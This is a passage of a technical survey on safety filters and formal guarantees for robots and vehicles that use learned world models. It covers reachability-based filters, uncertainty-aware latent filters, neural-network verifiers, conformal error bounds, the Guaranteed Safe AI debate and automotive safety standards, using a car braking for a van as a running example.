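The worst margin from here on is the smaller of the present margin and the worst margin that follows the best available action. Because this value is a minimum, no amount of good driving can offset a crash, as it could if the value were a sum of rewards. Designers also don't have to choose the size of a collision penalty.

If the car can only brake, at 5 metres per second squared, it needs v²/10 metres to stop from speed v, so the safety value V is the gap minus v²/10. At 25 metres per second, V is 7.5 when the van is 70 metres away and −12.5 when it is 50 metres away. In the second case the car hasn't hit the van yet, but no controller can prevent the collision. The states where V is not negative form the set that *Dexterous In-Hand Object Pose Reaching with Learned Safety Filters* (2026) describes as the largest from which a controller can keep the system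 safe for all time.

At each step, the filter computes the safety value, V, of the state that the planned action would lead to. If V is above a threshold, usually zero or slightly more, the filter allows the action. Otherwise it applies the action that leads to the highest V. With the van 64 metres away, V is 1.5. Holding speed for another tenth of a second would lower it to −1, so the filter brakes, which keeps V at 1.5.

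This filter does nothing until the last moment and then takes over completely. Control barrier functions, which *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions* (2026) treats together with Hamilton–Jacobi reachability, are the other standard form and can intervene gradually. Engineers choose a function h that is positive in safe states and limit how fast it may shrink:

h(f(s,a)) ≥ (1 − α) · h(s)

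The filter then picks the action that meets this condition and is closest to the planned one. If h is the gap minus v²/10 and α is 0.1, the car must start to slow when the van is 87.5 metres away. At 82.5 metres it needs to brake at only 1 metre per second squared.

*When World Models Lie* (Cao and Bansal, 2026) points out that both methods normally require a known model and a precisely defined failure set. Exact Hamilton–Jacobi solutions also need a grid over all states. With 100 points per dimension, a three-dimensional state needs a million grid points and a six-dimensional one needs a trillion, so the method can't work directly on camera images, which have far more dimensions.

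### Learning the filter in a world model

Some failures, such as sweets spilling out of an open bag, are easy to recognise in a photograph but very hard to write as equations. To handle such failures, Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025) moved the Hamilton–Jacobi calculation into a world model's latent space (*Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*).

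They train a world model on recorded images and actions, including some failures. A small network then learns from labelled images to give latent states a margin ℓ(z), which is negative for failures. Finally, reinforcement learning finds the safety value and a fallback policy using only sequences simulated by the model. The equation needs a discount factor γ close to 1 so that the learning converges:

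V(z) = (1−γ)·ℓ(z) + γ · min{ ℓ(z), maxₐ V(z′) }

Here z′ is the latent state that the model predicts after action a. In the first experiment, each simulated sequence started from a recorded image and lasted at most 25 steps, to stay close to the data. When the robot runs, the model predicts one step ahead for the proposed action, and the fallback policy takes over if V(z′) is at or below a threshold. The threshold on the real robot was 0.3, because a positive threshold allows for numerical errors and delays.

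The first experiment used a simulated car that moves at constant speed and must steer around a round obstacle. Its state has only three numbers, so the researchers could use a grid to compute exactly which states were safe. The latent filter, which received an image and the car's heading, wrongly classified 0.3% of states as safe and 2.1% as unsafe. The researchers tested 250 starting points from which the exact controller could avoid the obstacle. The latent fallback policy avoided it from 240 of them, and a policy trained with the true state and dynamics avoided it from 246.

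In the second, a simulated arm had to lift a green block from between two red ones without knocking either over. The arm could touch and tilt the red blocks, so a rule against contact would not have worked. The base policy was a DreamerV3 agent whose reward already penalized toppling. Over 50 trials, it knocked a block over 36% of the time. The filter reduced this to 20% and raised the success rate from 64% to 80%. In one recorded failure, the safety value turned negative at step 14, when the blocks began to tip. The classifier alone did not detect a failure until step 28, after they had fallen.

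They also compared the filter with a learned estimate of the probability of failure. With one threshold, that method left 4% of tasks unfinished and still failed in 28%. With a slightly stricter one, it left 70% unfinished and failed in 22%.

In a hardware test, a robot arm had to pick up an open bag of Skittles. The world model learned from 1,300 recordings, 150 of which showed deliberate spills. The researchers trained one policy on demonstrations with the bag secretly sealed, so it learned to lift the bag by the wrong end. Without the filter, this policy spilled sweets in 11 of 15 trials. With the filter, it spilled in 4, and in 3 of those only one sweet fell out. The filter didn't hinder a well-trained policy, which spilled one sweet in 15 trials with or without it.

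The same filter worked on Skittles bags of other colours and on a table with a black cloth. It failed to prevent spills from two kinds of M&M's, whose bags are stiffer. Nakamura and colleagues suggest that the encoder recognised the new bags as similar but that the learned dynamics didn't generalise to them. If this is right, a filter trained on dry roads could recognise a van on a wet road and still brake too late.

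### A filter with the planner's errors

A latent safety filter often uses the same world model as the planner it checks. If the encoder maps a road with a stopped van to the latent state of an open road, the planner will propose holding speed and the filter will compute a high safety value for that action. The filter misses the error because it starts from the same wrong latent state as the planner.

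Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025), in *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, give an example of an error in the predicted dynamics. A simulated car must avoid a circle and a rectangle, but the training data include no examples of it entering the rectangle. When the model simulates a drive into the rectangle, it predicts that the car jumps to a safe place elsewhere on the map.

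The Bellman equation then spreads this error to other states. Suppose the car is just outside the rectangle and has three steering options. Two lead to states with a correct safety value of −0.2. For the third, the model predicts the jump, and the safety value is 0.5. The equation takes the maximum over actions, so the filter classifies the present state as safe and the fallback policy learns to steer into the rectangle, which is the kind of model exploitation the filter is supposed to prevent.

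Missing data can also make a filter too cautious. Nakamura and colleagues trained one world model on recordings in which the car never turned right. The resulting filter classified states as unsafe if the car could escape only by turning right. The safety value alone isn't enough to tell which kind of mistake a filter is making.

### Treating unfamiliar predictions as failures

Seo and colleagues' remedy, called UNISafe, adds unfamiliar predictions to the failure set. An ensemble of 5 or 10 small networks learns to predict the world model's next latent state, and a score u measures their disagreement. The score leaves out the spread that each network attributes to chance. The new margin is

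ℓ̃ = min{ ℓ(z), κ(ε − u) }

where κ is a positive constant and ε is a threshold. If u exceeds ε, the margin is negative, and the filter treats the step as a failure even if the predicted scene looks safe. In the example above, the jump would no longer count as an escape. MOReL's absorbing state works in a similar way, but UNISafe also avoids states from which the machine could not help reaching unfamiliar ones.

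The researchers set the threshold ε by conformal prediction on held-out recordings. In the simulated tasks, 95% of new recordings that resemble the training data should have at least 95% of their steps below ε. This limits false alarms but not missed failures, because the calibration uses only familiar recordings.

The UNISafe experiments on the simulated car used deliberately poor data, with 1,000 careful drives and 50 random ones. The plain latent filter classified 30% of unsafe states as safe, and UNISafe classified 5% as safe. From 181 difficult starting points, the car stayed safe in 63% of cases with the plain filter and 82% with UNISafe. From about 10,000 ordinary starting points, it stayed safe about equally often with either filter (98% and 97%). The two filters were equally accurate when the data included 500 or more random drives, so UNISafe helps most when recordings of danger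 are scarce.

In a harder simulated task, a robot arm had to pull the middle block out of a stack of three. The table shows the share of trials in which blocks fell, for two base policies and two versions of the task. The last column shows the share of UNISafe trials that ran out of time.

| Version and base policy | No filter | Plain latent filter | UNISafe | Unfinished with UNISafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
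| Normal, DreamerV3 | 41% | 30% | 20% | 8% |
| Normal, imitation policy | 44% | 51% | 15% | 28% |
| Varied blocks, DreamerV3 | 52% | 49% | 22% | 14% |
| Varied blocks, imitation policy | 58% | 62% | 31% | 31% |

With the imitation policy, the plain filter did worse than no filter, probably because its fallback policy sometimes took actions that were safe only in the model. Compared with no filter, UNISafe cut failures by about half or more in every row, but it overrode far more actions than the plain filter did (38% compared with 7% in the first row).

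The filters' results differed most on a real robot arm playing Jenga. When the researchers replayed 50 recorded action sequences that had made the tower collapse, it collapsed again in 82% of the replays with the plain filter and in 8% with UNISafe.

If even the fallback action is unfamiliar, UNISafe halts and waits for a person. This is sensible for a robot arm beside a Jenga tower but not for a car at 25 metres per second. Like MOReL, UNISafe may also treat hard braking as a failure if the recordings contain few examples of it.

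### Errors that the networks share

Cao and Bansal tested UNISafe on an error that all its networks share. They added a slippery zone in which the simulated car moved 1.5 times as fast as in its training data. UNISafe's disagreement score stayed below its threshold until the car hit the obstacle.

After each step, the proposed filter measures the model's error directly, as the distance between the latent state the model predicted and the one the encoder computes from the new image. It uses recent errors to set a radius around the next prediction, then takes the lowest safety value found within that radius. In the slippery zone, the measured error rose sharply, the radius grew, and the fallback policy steered the car away in time.

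The new filter was also tested on a real arm that had to tip a tomato from a dustpan into a bin, in 480 runs that replayed recorded successes and failures. With delayed images, it rescued twice as many failing runs as the best of the other filters. Under similar disturbances in simulation, UNISafe had the fewest failures but often stalled, and the new filter finished more tasks.

The filter becomes more cautious only after the model makes an error. The method also can't detect a van that the encoder leaves out, because the predicted and encoded latent states would both represent an empty road.

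### A separate encoder for the filter

In *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models*, Mootz, Amani and Akhavian (2026) tested how much information an encoder can leave out. A planner steers a ball through a maze with a randomly placed block, which appears in the camera images but not in the ball's position and speed. They built 600 pairs of scenes that differed only in the block's position, so that the same push was safe in one scene and caused a collision in the other.

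A filter that used the planner's latent state made the same decision for both scenes in every pair, blocking the push in 484 pairs and allowing it in 116. When safety labels were added to the world model's training, the filter distinguished the two scenes in only 10% of pairs. A filter that used a separate encoder, trained only to predict safety from the same images, distinguished them in 86%.

The researchers set each filter's threshold to accept about 2% of dangerous actions. All three filters met this target on average, but the one that used the planner's latent state accepted 15% of the actions that were dangerous because of the block. The researchers then ran the planner with each filter. The table shows goals as a share of the episodes in which the ball could reach the goal, and contacts as a share of all episodes.

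| Filter | Goals reached | Hit a wall | Hit the block |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72% | 37% | 11% |
| Planner's latent state | 39% | 1% | 3% |
| Latent state also trained on safety labels | 32% | 0% | 1% |
| Separate safety encoder | 72% | 6% | 1% |
| True state, for reference | 74% | 3% | 0% |

The first two latent filters avoided the block mainly by stopping the ball, which they did in more than 60% of episodes. The separate encoder preserved the planner's success rate and prevented most collisions. This is the most direct evidence here that a filter should not depend on the planner's representation, though it comes from one simulated maze and one world model. The separate encoder also relies on the same camera and on recorded examples of danger, so it shares some of the planner's blind spots.

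### Constraints chosen while the robot runs

The filters above have a fixed failure set, and changing it requires retraining. *AnySafe* (Agrawal, Seo and colleagues, 2025) lets the user specify a constraint with a picture. For example, if the robot must not sweep sweets into one corner of a table, the user provides a photograph of sweets in that corner.

The filter encodes a photograph of the forbidden situation as a latent state z_c and learns a safety value V(z; z_c), where z is the current latent state. The safety margin is the negative of the similarity between z and z_c, so it falls as the scene looks more like the photograph. During training, any recorded image can serve as the constraint. The world model's own latent states gave a poor measure of similarity, so an extra network learns from labelled positions which differences matter. In the simulated car task, the filter classified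 48% of unsafe states as safe without this network and 8% with it.

The flexible filter performed about as well as one trained on a single obstacle, with its fallback policy keeping the simulated car safe for 92% of starting points, against 91%. Users can also choose how close the machine may come to an obstacle. When one filter was calibrated for distances of 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5 metres, the car's closest approach averaged 0.38, 0.48 and 0.57 metres.

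One experiment compared AnySafe with three fixed filters, each trained for a different region, on a real robot arm that swept sweets with a brush. When the constraint image showed a place between two of the regions, AnySafe detected the danger and none of the fixed filters did. *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (2026) pursues the same goal with constraints given in words.

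AnySafe handles only constraints that resemble images in the world model's training data. For example, a photograph of a stopped van is useful as a constraint only if that data included similar images.

### Searching for bad but plausible futures

The same action can also have several possible outcomes. If the van ahead pulls out one time in a hundred, a set of ten simulated futures will include that event less than 10% of the time. *StressDream* (Seo, Veer and colleagues, 2026) deliberately searches for such futures.

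StressDream works on diffusion models, which turn random noise into video. When the starting images and actions are fixed, the noise alone determines which future the model generates. StressDream generates a video, asks a vision-language model whether it matches a description such as "a collision occurs", and adjusts the noise to make the answer "yes" more likely. It repeats this 10 or 20 times. A second term in the objective keeps the noise statistically similar to ordinary random noise. Without it, the search produced failures that could not really happen.

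On recordings of real robot failures, StressDream raised the share reproduced in the model's videos from 54% to 94%. The researchers then used it to fine-tune a robot policy on successful demonstrations. They cut a demonstration's weight to a tenth if its steered future ended in failure, so demonstrations that worked by luck had less influence on the policy. The policy's success rate rose from 39% to 71%.

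StressDream takes several minutes to simulate each future, so it can test and train policies but can't filter actions on a moving car. It also finds only what the model has learned. A driving model that had not trained on collisions could not generate one, even with steering. StressDream therefore addresses chance events that the model represents, while UNISafe addresses situations that the model has not learned.

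### Backup controllers that need no learned model

A simpler filter uses a backup controller, a fixed manoeuvre such as braking to a stop. The filter accepts an action only if the backup could still bring the machine to a safe state afterwards. Mootz and colleagues define a state as recoverable if the backup, starting there, avoids failure for a fixed number of steps and ends somewhere it can stay safe indefinitely. In their maze, the backup braked the ball. In 2,500 simulated checks, the ball had stopped after ten braking actions and touched nothing afterwards.

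For the van, the check requires only the gap, the speed and the formula v²/10. If a radar measures the gap, an error in the camera model's latent state can't affect the result, which is the main advantage over a latent filter.

Engineers can use this kind of backup controller when the machine has a safe state to go to, sensors measure the relevant quantities directly, and they can write down what counts as failure. Cars and many robot arms meet these conditions for collisions. An aircraft in flight can't stop, so its backup would have to be another manoeuvre, such as a climb or a holding pattern. Nobody has a simple model of the danger for spilled sweets or a falling Jenga tower, so a latent filter may be the only option. A latent filter needs recordings of the failure, or at least enough safe recordings to detect unfamiliar situations.

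A car could use a braking check for collisions and a latent filter for dangers the braking formula doesn't cover, with the braking check taking priority. Engineers can also combine a learned check with a known backup, as Mootz and colleagues did, but the learned check may still fail to trigger the brakes.

A fixed backup is also more restrictive than a full Hamilton–Jacobi filter, because it considers only one escape manoeuvre. With the van 50 metres ahead, the car can't stop in time, but it might still be able to steer onto an empty hard shoulder. The known model can be wrong too. On a wet road where the car can brake at only 3 metres per second squared, it needs 104 metres to stop instead of 62. If engineers always use the wet-road figure, the car will brake for the van about 40 metres earlier than it needs to on a dry road.

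## What can be proved about a controller that uses a learned model

The braking rule v²/10 is provably safe as long as the brakes and the radar work as assumed. For a similar proof about a controller with a learned model, engineers need to prove that the plan is safe in the model and to bound how far the real car can stray from the model's predictions. Without that bound, the proof would apply only to the model. If the model predicts that the car will stop at least 3 metres short of the van, for every speed and gap in some range, and this prediction is never wrong by more than 2 metres, then the real car will stop at least 1 metre short.

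### Proving that a plan is safe in the model

A neural-network verifier computes bounds on a network's output that hold for every input in a set, such as every speed between 24 and 26 metres per second. Testing the network, even on a million inputs, can miss a failure at an input in between. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) explains how one verifier, α,β-CROWN, computes such bounds for controllers. α,β-CROWN took first place among the 13 tools in this year's verifier contest, which is described in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026).

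Most networks alternate between weighted sums and a simple nonlinear function, often ReLU(x), which equals x when x is positive and 0 otherwise. Weighted sums are easy to bound exactly. If the input to a ReLU lies between ℓ and u, with ℓ negative and u positive, the verifier encloses the function between two straight lines:

αx ≤ ReLU(x) ≤ u(x − ℓ)/(u − ℓ), for any α between 0 and 1

Suppose part of a network computes x − ReLU(x), with x between −1 and 1. The result is never above 0. A crude method treats the two appearances of x as unrelated, so it combines x ≤ 1 with ReLU(x) ≥ 0 and concludes that the result is at most 1. A verifier that bounds ReLU with straight lines can use ReLU(x) ≥ αx for any α between 0 and 1. The result is then at most (1 − α)x, and choosing α = 1 gives the exact bound of 0. The verifier searches for good values of α automatically. It carries the lines back through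 the network from output to input, which takes about as much computation as one backward pass in training.

The lines can still be too loose to show whether the requirement holds. For x between −1 and 1, the upper line passes through 0.5 at x = 0, where ReLU is 0. The verifier then splits the input range and bounds each piece separately. If it splits at 0, ReLU is exactly a straight line on each half, so the gap disappears. A graphics processor can bound tens of thousands of pieces at once. The verifier also searches for a counterexample, an input that breaks the requirement. It ends with a proof, a counterexample or, if time runs out, no answer.

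Engineers can give the verifier the policy, the learned dynamics and the safety requirement as one combined function. To check several steps ahead, the verifier bounds the states the car could reach after one step, then repeats the process using that set as the starting point for the next step. The bounds get looser each time, because a box around the reachable states also contains combinations of values that no real starting state would produce. *Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning with Certified Neural Dynamics* (2026) describes how to reduce this loosening by making the upper and lower linear bounds parallel. Each predicted value then remains a linear function of the starting state plus an error interval, which preserves the relationships between the values.

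A different kind of proof covers unlimited time. Engineers choose a function V, called a Lyapunov function, that is 0 at the target state and positive elsewhere. The verifier then checks every state in a box where V is below some level ρ. From each of these states, one step of the controller must reduce V by at least a fraction κ and stay inside the box. If the check passes, V shrinks by at least that fraction at every future step, so with κ = 0.1 it falls below a tenth of its starting value within 22 steps.

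Li and colleagues extend this to systems with disturbances. If a disturbance can add at most ν to V at each step, the state stays in the safe region as long as ν is at most κρ. With κ = 0.1 and ρ = 1, the controller can tolerate disturbances that add at most 0.1 to V per step. The learned model's error can be treated as one of these disturbances, but the verifier cannot determine its size because verification doesn't involve the real machine.

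### How far verifiers scale

The contest's problems are examples of what researchers now try to verify. The last column of the table gives the number of inputs the verifier has to consider.

| Benchmark | What the network does | Parameters | Inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSNC-ReLU | Keeps a simulated quadrotor stable | 275 | 6 |
| ACAS Xu | Helps aircraft avoid collisions | 13,000 | 5 |
| LinearizeNN | Steers a taxiing aircraft from camera images | 203,000 | 4 |
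| cGAN | Draws a vehicle ahead and estimates its distance | 500,000 to 68 million | 5 |
| ViT | Classifies small images | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 |
| VGGNet-16 | Classifies photographs | 138 million | about 150,000 |

The number of inputs matters as much as the size of the network. Cutting each of 5 inputs into ten parts gives 100,000 pieces, which a graphics processor can handle. Halving each of 3,072 inputs would give more than 10^924 pieces. The image problems are therefore easier in other ways. In the ViT benchmark, each pixel may change by only 1/255 of its range, and the designers made the two networks shallow and narrow because ordinary vision transformers are hard to verify. The networks classify only about 60% of images correctly. By comparison, openpilot's driving simulator has 2 billion parameters.

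The LinearizeNN and cGAN problems avoid the large input size of camera images by putting a second network in front of the one under test. In cGAN, a generator takes a distance and four numbers that describe the surroundings, and produces an image of a vehicle at that distance. The verifier then checks that the distance estimated from the image is close to the input distance. This reduces thousands of pixels to five inputs, but the proof covers only images that the generator can produce, which may not include, for example, a van standing half across a lane.

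Rounding is a smaller problem. Verifiers usually assume exact arithmetic, but networks run with limited precision, so a network proved to meet its requirement by a tiny margin may fail to meet it when run. The contest organisers put counterexamples that work only within a tolerance of 0.0001 in a separate category. A controller with a margin of half a metre is unlikely to be affected.

### Turning past errors into a bound

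Split conformal prediction is the usual way to bound the model's error without knowing how the real machine works. Engineers measure the model's error on each of n recordings that were not used to train it. They sort the errors from smallest to largest and take the one at position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, where α is the acceptable risk. With 99 errors and a 5% risk, that is position 100 × 0.95 = 95. If the 95th error is 1.8 metres, the next error will be at most 1.8 metres with a probability of at least 95%.

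The reasoning needs no assumption about the network or the shape of the error distribution. It does require the 99 earlier errors and the next one to be exchangeable, which means that shuffling them would not change their probabilities. The next error is then equally likely to take any of the 100 places when all 100 are sorted, and in 95 of those places it is no larger than the bound.

The 95% is an average over many possible sets of calibration errors. For a particular set of 99 errors, the true figure usually lies between about 91% and 98%.

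A plan has many steps, and the car is safe only if the bound holds at all of them. The simplest way to cover ten steps is a union bound: the chance of at least one failure is no more than the sum of the separate chances. To keep the total at 5%, each step is allowed a 0.5% chance of failure. With 99 recorded errors, the bound would have to be the 100th smallest error (99.5 rounded up), which does not exist, so there is no finite bound. The method needs at least 199 errors. With exactly 199, the bound is the largest of them, so one bad recording can determine the margin for every plan.

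A risk of α requires at least 1/α − 1 recorded errors. Suppose the car makes ten decisions a second and the engineers want at most a 1% chance per hour that any error exceeds its bound. An hour contains 36,000 steps, so dividing the 1% evenly among them gives each step a risk of one in 3.6 million. That requires 3,599,999 errors, or 100 hours of driving. Nobody can rule out an event that happens once in 100 hours by watching for less time than that. In practice, the car would have to drive much longer, because errors a tenth of a second apart are nearly identical.

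### Planning with the bound

A 2026 method called ReCORS, from Ma, Kantaros and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Reachability for Safe Control in Unknown Environments*, joins both halves of the proof. The researchers learn a dynamics model and a policy, then calibrate the model's error at each step of runs under that policy. This gives a region around each predicted state that should contain the real one. A verifier such as α,β-CROWN, or a simpler check where the limits allow it, tests whether any region touches the unsafe set. They repeat the test from N new starting states and count the number M that pass. The probability that a run is safe is then at least

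(M/N − √(log(2/δ)/(2N))) · (1 − α) · (1 − δ)

The square root term allows for chance variation in which starting states are sampled, and δ is the risk that this allowance is too small. Ma and colleagues used 1,000 calibration runs, N = 2,000, α = 0.1 and δ = 0.05. Even if all 2,000 starting states pass, the formula gives 0.97 × 0.9 × 0.95, or about 83%, so these settings cannot certify any controller as more than about 83% safe. Certifying 99% would take about 60,000 starting states that all pass, with α and δ at about 0.1%.

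The theorem also requires 90% coverage from every starting state, whereas split conformal prediction provides it only on average over starting states. This looks easy to fix. Subtracting the 10% risk instead of multiplying by 0.9 needs only average coverage and gives almost the same 83% when every state passes.

On a simulated cart and pole, Ma and colleagues' method, ReCORS, could guarantee safety with high probability for at least 50 steps, or 2.5 seconds. None of the five rival methods had a useful guarantee beyond 20 steps. This is partly because ReCORS trains the policy to be easy to verify and the model to be most accurate about the quantities that the safety limits depend on. In the drone tasks, two rivals had long guarantees, but only because their drones had learned to hover almost in place. ReCORS assumes that the controller observes the full state, which a car with cameras does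 not.

*Pixels to Proofs* (Nath, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2026) starts from camera images instead. An encoder compresses each image into a few numbers (12 in two of the tasks), and a small network predicts how these numbers and their rate of change will evolve. Conformal prediction bounds the difference between the predicted latent state and the one the encoder computes from the next image. The bound is an ellipsoid rather than a single distance, so it can be tight in directions where the model is accurate.

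The planner chooses a sequence of actions together with feedback rules that correct for deviations. It uses the error bound to compute a tube, the set of all latent states that the machine could reach while following the plan. The whole tube must stay on the safe side of a classifier that recognises forbidden situations, with a threshold that the researchers also set by conformal prediction. It must also stay inside an in-distribution set, an ellipsoid that contains about 90% of the calibration states. If the total risk allowed for a plan of T steps is δ, each step is allowed a risk of δ/T.

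The table covers two simulated tasks, one in which an arm has to move a cube without lifting its gripper above 9 centimetres and one in which two arms have to carry a rope over an obstacle. Each figure comes from about 35 trials. The controller in the second row keeps the forbidden regions and the in-distribution set but plans as if the predictions were exact.

| Controller | Cube, stayed safe | Cube, safe and reached goal | Rope, stayed safe | Rope, safe and reached goal |
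|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planner with error bounds | 94% | 94% | 100% | 89% |
| Planner without error bounds | 31% | 28% | 69% | 61% |
| Latent safety filter | 0% | 0% | 37% | 37% |
| No safety limits | 0% | 0% | 54% | 54% |

The error bounds account for most of the improvement. The safety filter is Nakamura and colleagues' method, but Nath and colleagues trained it themselves for these tasks, which may partly explain its poor results.

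The proved guarantee is weaker than the experimental results. For the rope task, the allowed risk was set at 40%, so the guaranteed chance of staying within the limit is no better than 60%, although none of the 35 trials broke it. Even with no failures in 35 trials, the true failure rate could still be as high as 8%. Each guarantee covers a plan of only 5 or 10 steps, so the risk adds up over a longer task. The proof also replaces the network with a linear approximation around the plan and does not bound the difference, which a verifier might be able to do. Each decision took between 0.36 and 0.65 seconds, during which the car would travel 9 to 16 metres. The test on a real pair of arms used the ordinary planner, with no safety limits.

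Natraj, Sinopoli and Kantaros (2026), in *Conformal Constraint Tightening for Chance-Constrained Motion Planning with Unknown Dynamics*, use a simpler method that works with any planner. They draw 100 random planning problems, each with its own obstacles, start and goal. For each problem, they find plans that succeed in the model, run them on the true system, and record the largest distance between the predicted and actual paths. Conformal prediction turns the 100 distances into a single radius. The planner then enlarges every obstacle and shrinks the goal by that radius, and any plan that still succeeds in the model should succeed on the true system with the chosen probability.

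The test used a simulated drone with random disturbances and a learned model. With the required probability set to 90%, every plan the planner returned succeeded, compared with about 55% for a planner that did not account for model error. With the required probability set to 30%, about 80% of the returned plans succeeded. The larger radius leaves less room, so the planner finds a plan less often.

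The guaranteed probability is an average over all problems, including those for which the planner finds no plan. If the planner finds a plan for only half of the problems, and the radius fails in 10% of all problems, up to 20% of the returned plans could fail. The experiments showed no sign of this, but the theorem does not rule it out.

### When the planner changes the errors

These guarantees all depend on the model's errors during calibration resembling its errors in use, and the planner's choices affect the errors in use. If engineers calibrate the car's model on ordinary driving, where its error rarely exceeds half a metre, the resulting bound won't cover the 3-metre error that occurs when the car brakes hard for the van.

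Searching over plans makes this worse, because a planner tends to choose plans that the model overrates. Suppose the bound has a 5% chance of failing for each plan, independently of the others. If the planner compares 100 plans, there is a 99% chance that the bound fails for at least one of them, and it can be almost certain to fail for the plan the planner chooses.

Calibrating on runs of the finished controller, as Ma and colleagues do, avoids this problem because the errors come from the plans the controller actually chooses, but any change to the controller makes the calibration out of date. Natraj and colleagues instead define the error for each problem as the largest one over all plans that succeed in the model, so it doesn't matter which plan the planner picks. Nobody can run all of those plans, so they ran ten per problem, and the theorem does not strictly cover an untested plan with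 a larger error than those ten.

The calibration in *Pixels to Proofs* is open to more doubt. The main text describes a held-out set of recordings, but according to the appendix, this set comes from the same expert runs used to train the model. If the model trained on the same transitions, its errors on them will be too small. The expert's runs may also differ from the planner's. The in-distribution set limits this difference by keeping the planner near recorded states, but it excludes the most unusual 10% of those states, which in a car's recordings would probably include emergencies.

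A bound that holds for 99% of decisions on average can fail in every emergency if one decision in a hundred is an emergency. Engineers could calibrate the bound separately for an emergency such as hard braking, but they would need at least 99 examples of it to limit the risk of failure to 1%.

### Simplified models that a program can check completely

Researchers can replace a large network with a model small enough for a program called a model checker to examine every state, instead of bounding the network. Florent Delgrange, Ann Nowé and Guillermo Pérez did this in *Distillation of RL Policies with Formal Guarantees via Variational Abstraction of Markov Decision Processes* (2022). They trained an encoder that assigns each real state to one of a finite number of latent states, and learned the transition probabilities between the latent states. The model checker can then compute the exact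 probability that the policy reaches its goal in this model without a failure, with distant events discounted.

The remaining step is to bound the gap between this number and the real one. Let δ be the share of probability that the simplified model misplaces per step, averaged over the situations that the policy visits. The quantity of interest lies between 0 and 1, so each step adds at most δ to the error, and with discounting the total is at most

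γδ/(1 − γ)

With γ = 0.99 and δ = 0.001, the gap is at most about 0.1. If the model checker finds a 97% chance of success, the real chance is at least 87% on average over those situations. Unlike the simulation lemma, this bound depends only on the average error, which researchers can estimate by running the controller.

The researchers estimate δ by subtracting from 1 the probability that the model gave to the latent state that actually came next. The average of this number over many transitions is an upper limit on δ. Estimating that average to within 0.001 with 95% confidence takes about 1.5 million independent transitions. The method also counts real randomness as model error. If the van pulls out one time in ten, even a perfect model averages 0.18, so the method works best when there is little randomness.

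Because δ is averaged over one policy's behavior, the guarantee holds only for that policy. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (Delgrange, 2026) gives the example of a delivery robot that trains mainly in a warehouse's main corridor and later discovers a shortcut it has rarely used. The model predicts that the shortcut is safe, but forklifts use it, and none appear in the data. Delgrange proposes that the agent keep re-estimating the model's error for each region as it learns, and that the verifier mark the shortcut as uncertified until there is enough evidence.

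His agenda would make verification part of learning. Designers would write the task as a logical formula, such as "eventually deliver the package and never collide", and derive the reward from it. The agent would keep a set of models consistent with its data and change its policy only if the change is an improvement in all of them. In a new situation, a language model would write a small program describing it, a model checker would test the program against the formula, and the language model would use any counterexamples to revise the program.

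This is a research proposal without experiments. Its most attractive feature for a safety engineer is that people can read the program. An engineer can notice that the program leaves out forklifts, which nobody could tell from a network's weights. But the model checker only checks the program against the formula, so a program without forklifts would still pass.

### Guaranteed Safe AI and its critics

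Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) extended this approach to AI systems in general in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*. Their framework has a world model that describes how the AI system affects its surroundings, a specification of which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that produces a checkable proof that the system meets the specification in the world model. The guarantees can be probabilistic. In 2024, Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) set aside £59 million for Safeguarded AI, a programme that Dalrymple designed along these lines.

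"Towards Guaranteed Safe AI" ranks world models by how much confidence they deserve. A trained simulator that nobody can inspect ranks near the bottom. A model that human experts have fully audited ranks higher, and a model proved to be a sound simplification of the laws of physics ranks higher still. Nearly all the learned models in this report rank near the bottom of this scale.

Andrew Dickson argues in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) that mathematical proofs apply to symbols, so a proof about a physical system is only as good as the description of that system. He says nobody can collect detailed and recent enough data on something like a human body or a city, so the best available result is a guarantee about a rough approximation of the system over a short time.

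Supporters of the framework reply that the world model needn't be exact as long as it is conservative. A road model, for example, can allow every grip value between that of ice and that of dry asphalt instead of predicting the grip at each point, and a proof that holds for all these values holds for the real road. The system can also compare its predictions with observations and switch to a simple backup controller when they disagree.

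The disagreement is largely about how much a proof has to cover. When a car has to stop behind a van, few quantities matter, physics limits their range, and the car has a safe fallback, so a cautious model is feasible. For a requirement such as "cause no serious harm", nobody can list all the relevant quantities. A cautious model can allow for uncertain values, but not for a quantity the modellers never thought of. Observations can show that a world model is wrong and bound how often it has been wrong in familiar conditions, but they can't show that it leaves nothing out. Dickson's objection therefore seems right for broad guarantees and too strong for narrow ones.

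### Safety cases and standards

Engineers in aviation and other industries already work with incomplete proofs by writing a safety case, a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use, with evidence for each step. For the car, the claim might be that it does not hit stationary vehicles on motorways. The argument would include the verifier's proof, the conformal bound, test results and the independent braking check, and state the assumptions behind each.

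Zou (2026), in *What Today’s “World Models” Can and Cannot Tell Us About Safety*, explains why accurate prediction is not enough to show that a controller is safe. Learned models seldom represent operating limits, assumptions or safety constraints explicitly. A model may learn that collisions are more common in poor visibility, but an engineer cannot infer from this correlation how worsening visibility would affect a particular car's safety, since drivers on foggy roads may also be slower or more tired. Zou adds that the perception system, planner, simulator and safety case may each rest on different assumptions about uncertainty and acceptable risk. She plans to propose causal world models as a remedy.

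Engineers can at least check some of a safety case's assumptions while the system is in use. With a 5% conformal bound, about 50 errors in 1,000 decisions should exceed the bound. If 80 do, the calibration data almost certainly no longer resemble the road, and the car should slow down or hand over control. Errors tend to come in clusters, so the monitor should count separate episodes rather than single decisions. This check can reveal a gradual change, such as tyre wear, but a sudden emergency would be over before the monitor had enough data.

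Car makers work with several standards that are relevant to learned components. ISO 26262 covers faults, such as a broken sensor or a software bug. ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers hazards that occur without a fault, such as when a network misses a van while working as designed. ISO/PAS 8800, from December 2024, adds guidance on AI in road vehicles, including the data used to train and test it. UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products, calls for a safety case. These standards describe what developers should consider and document, but none sets an acceptable level of prediction error for a learned model.

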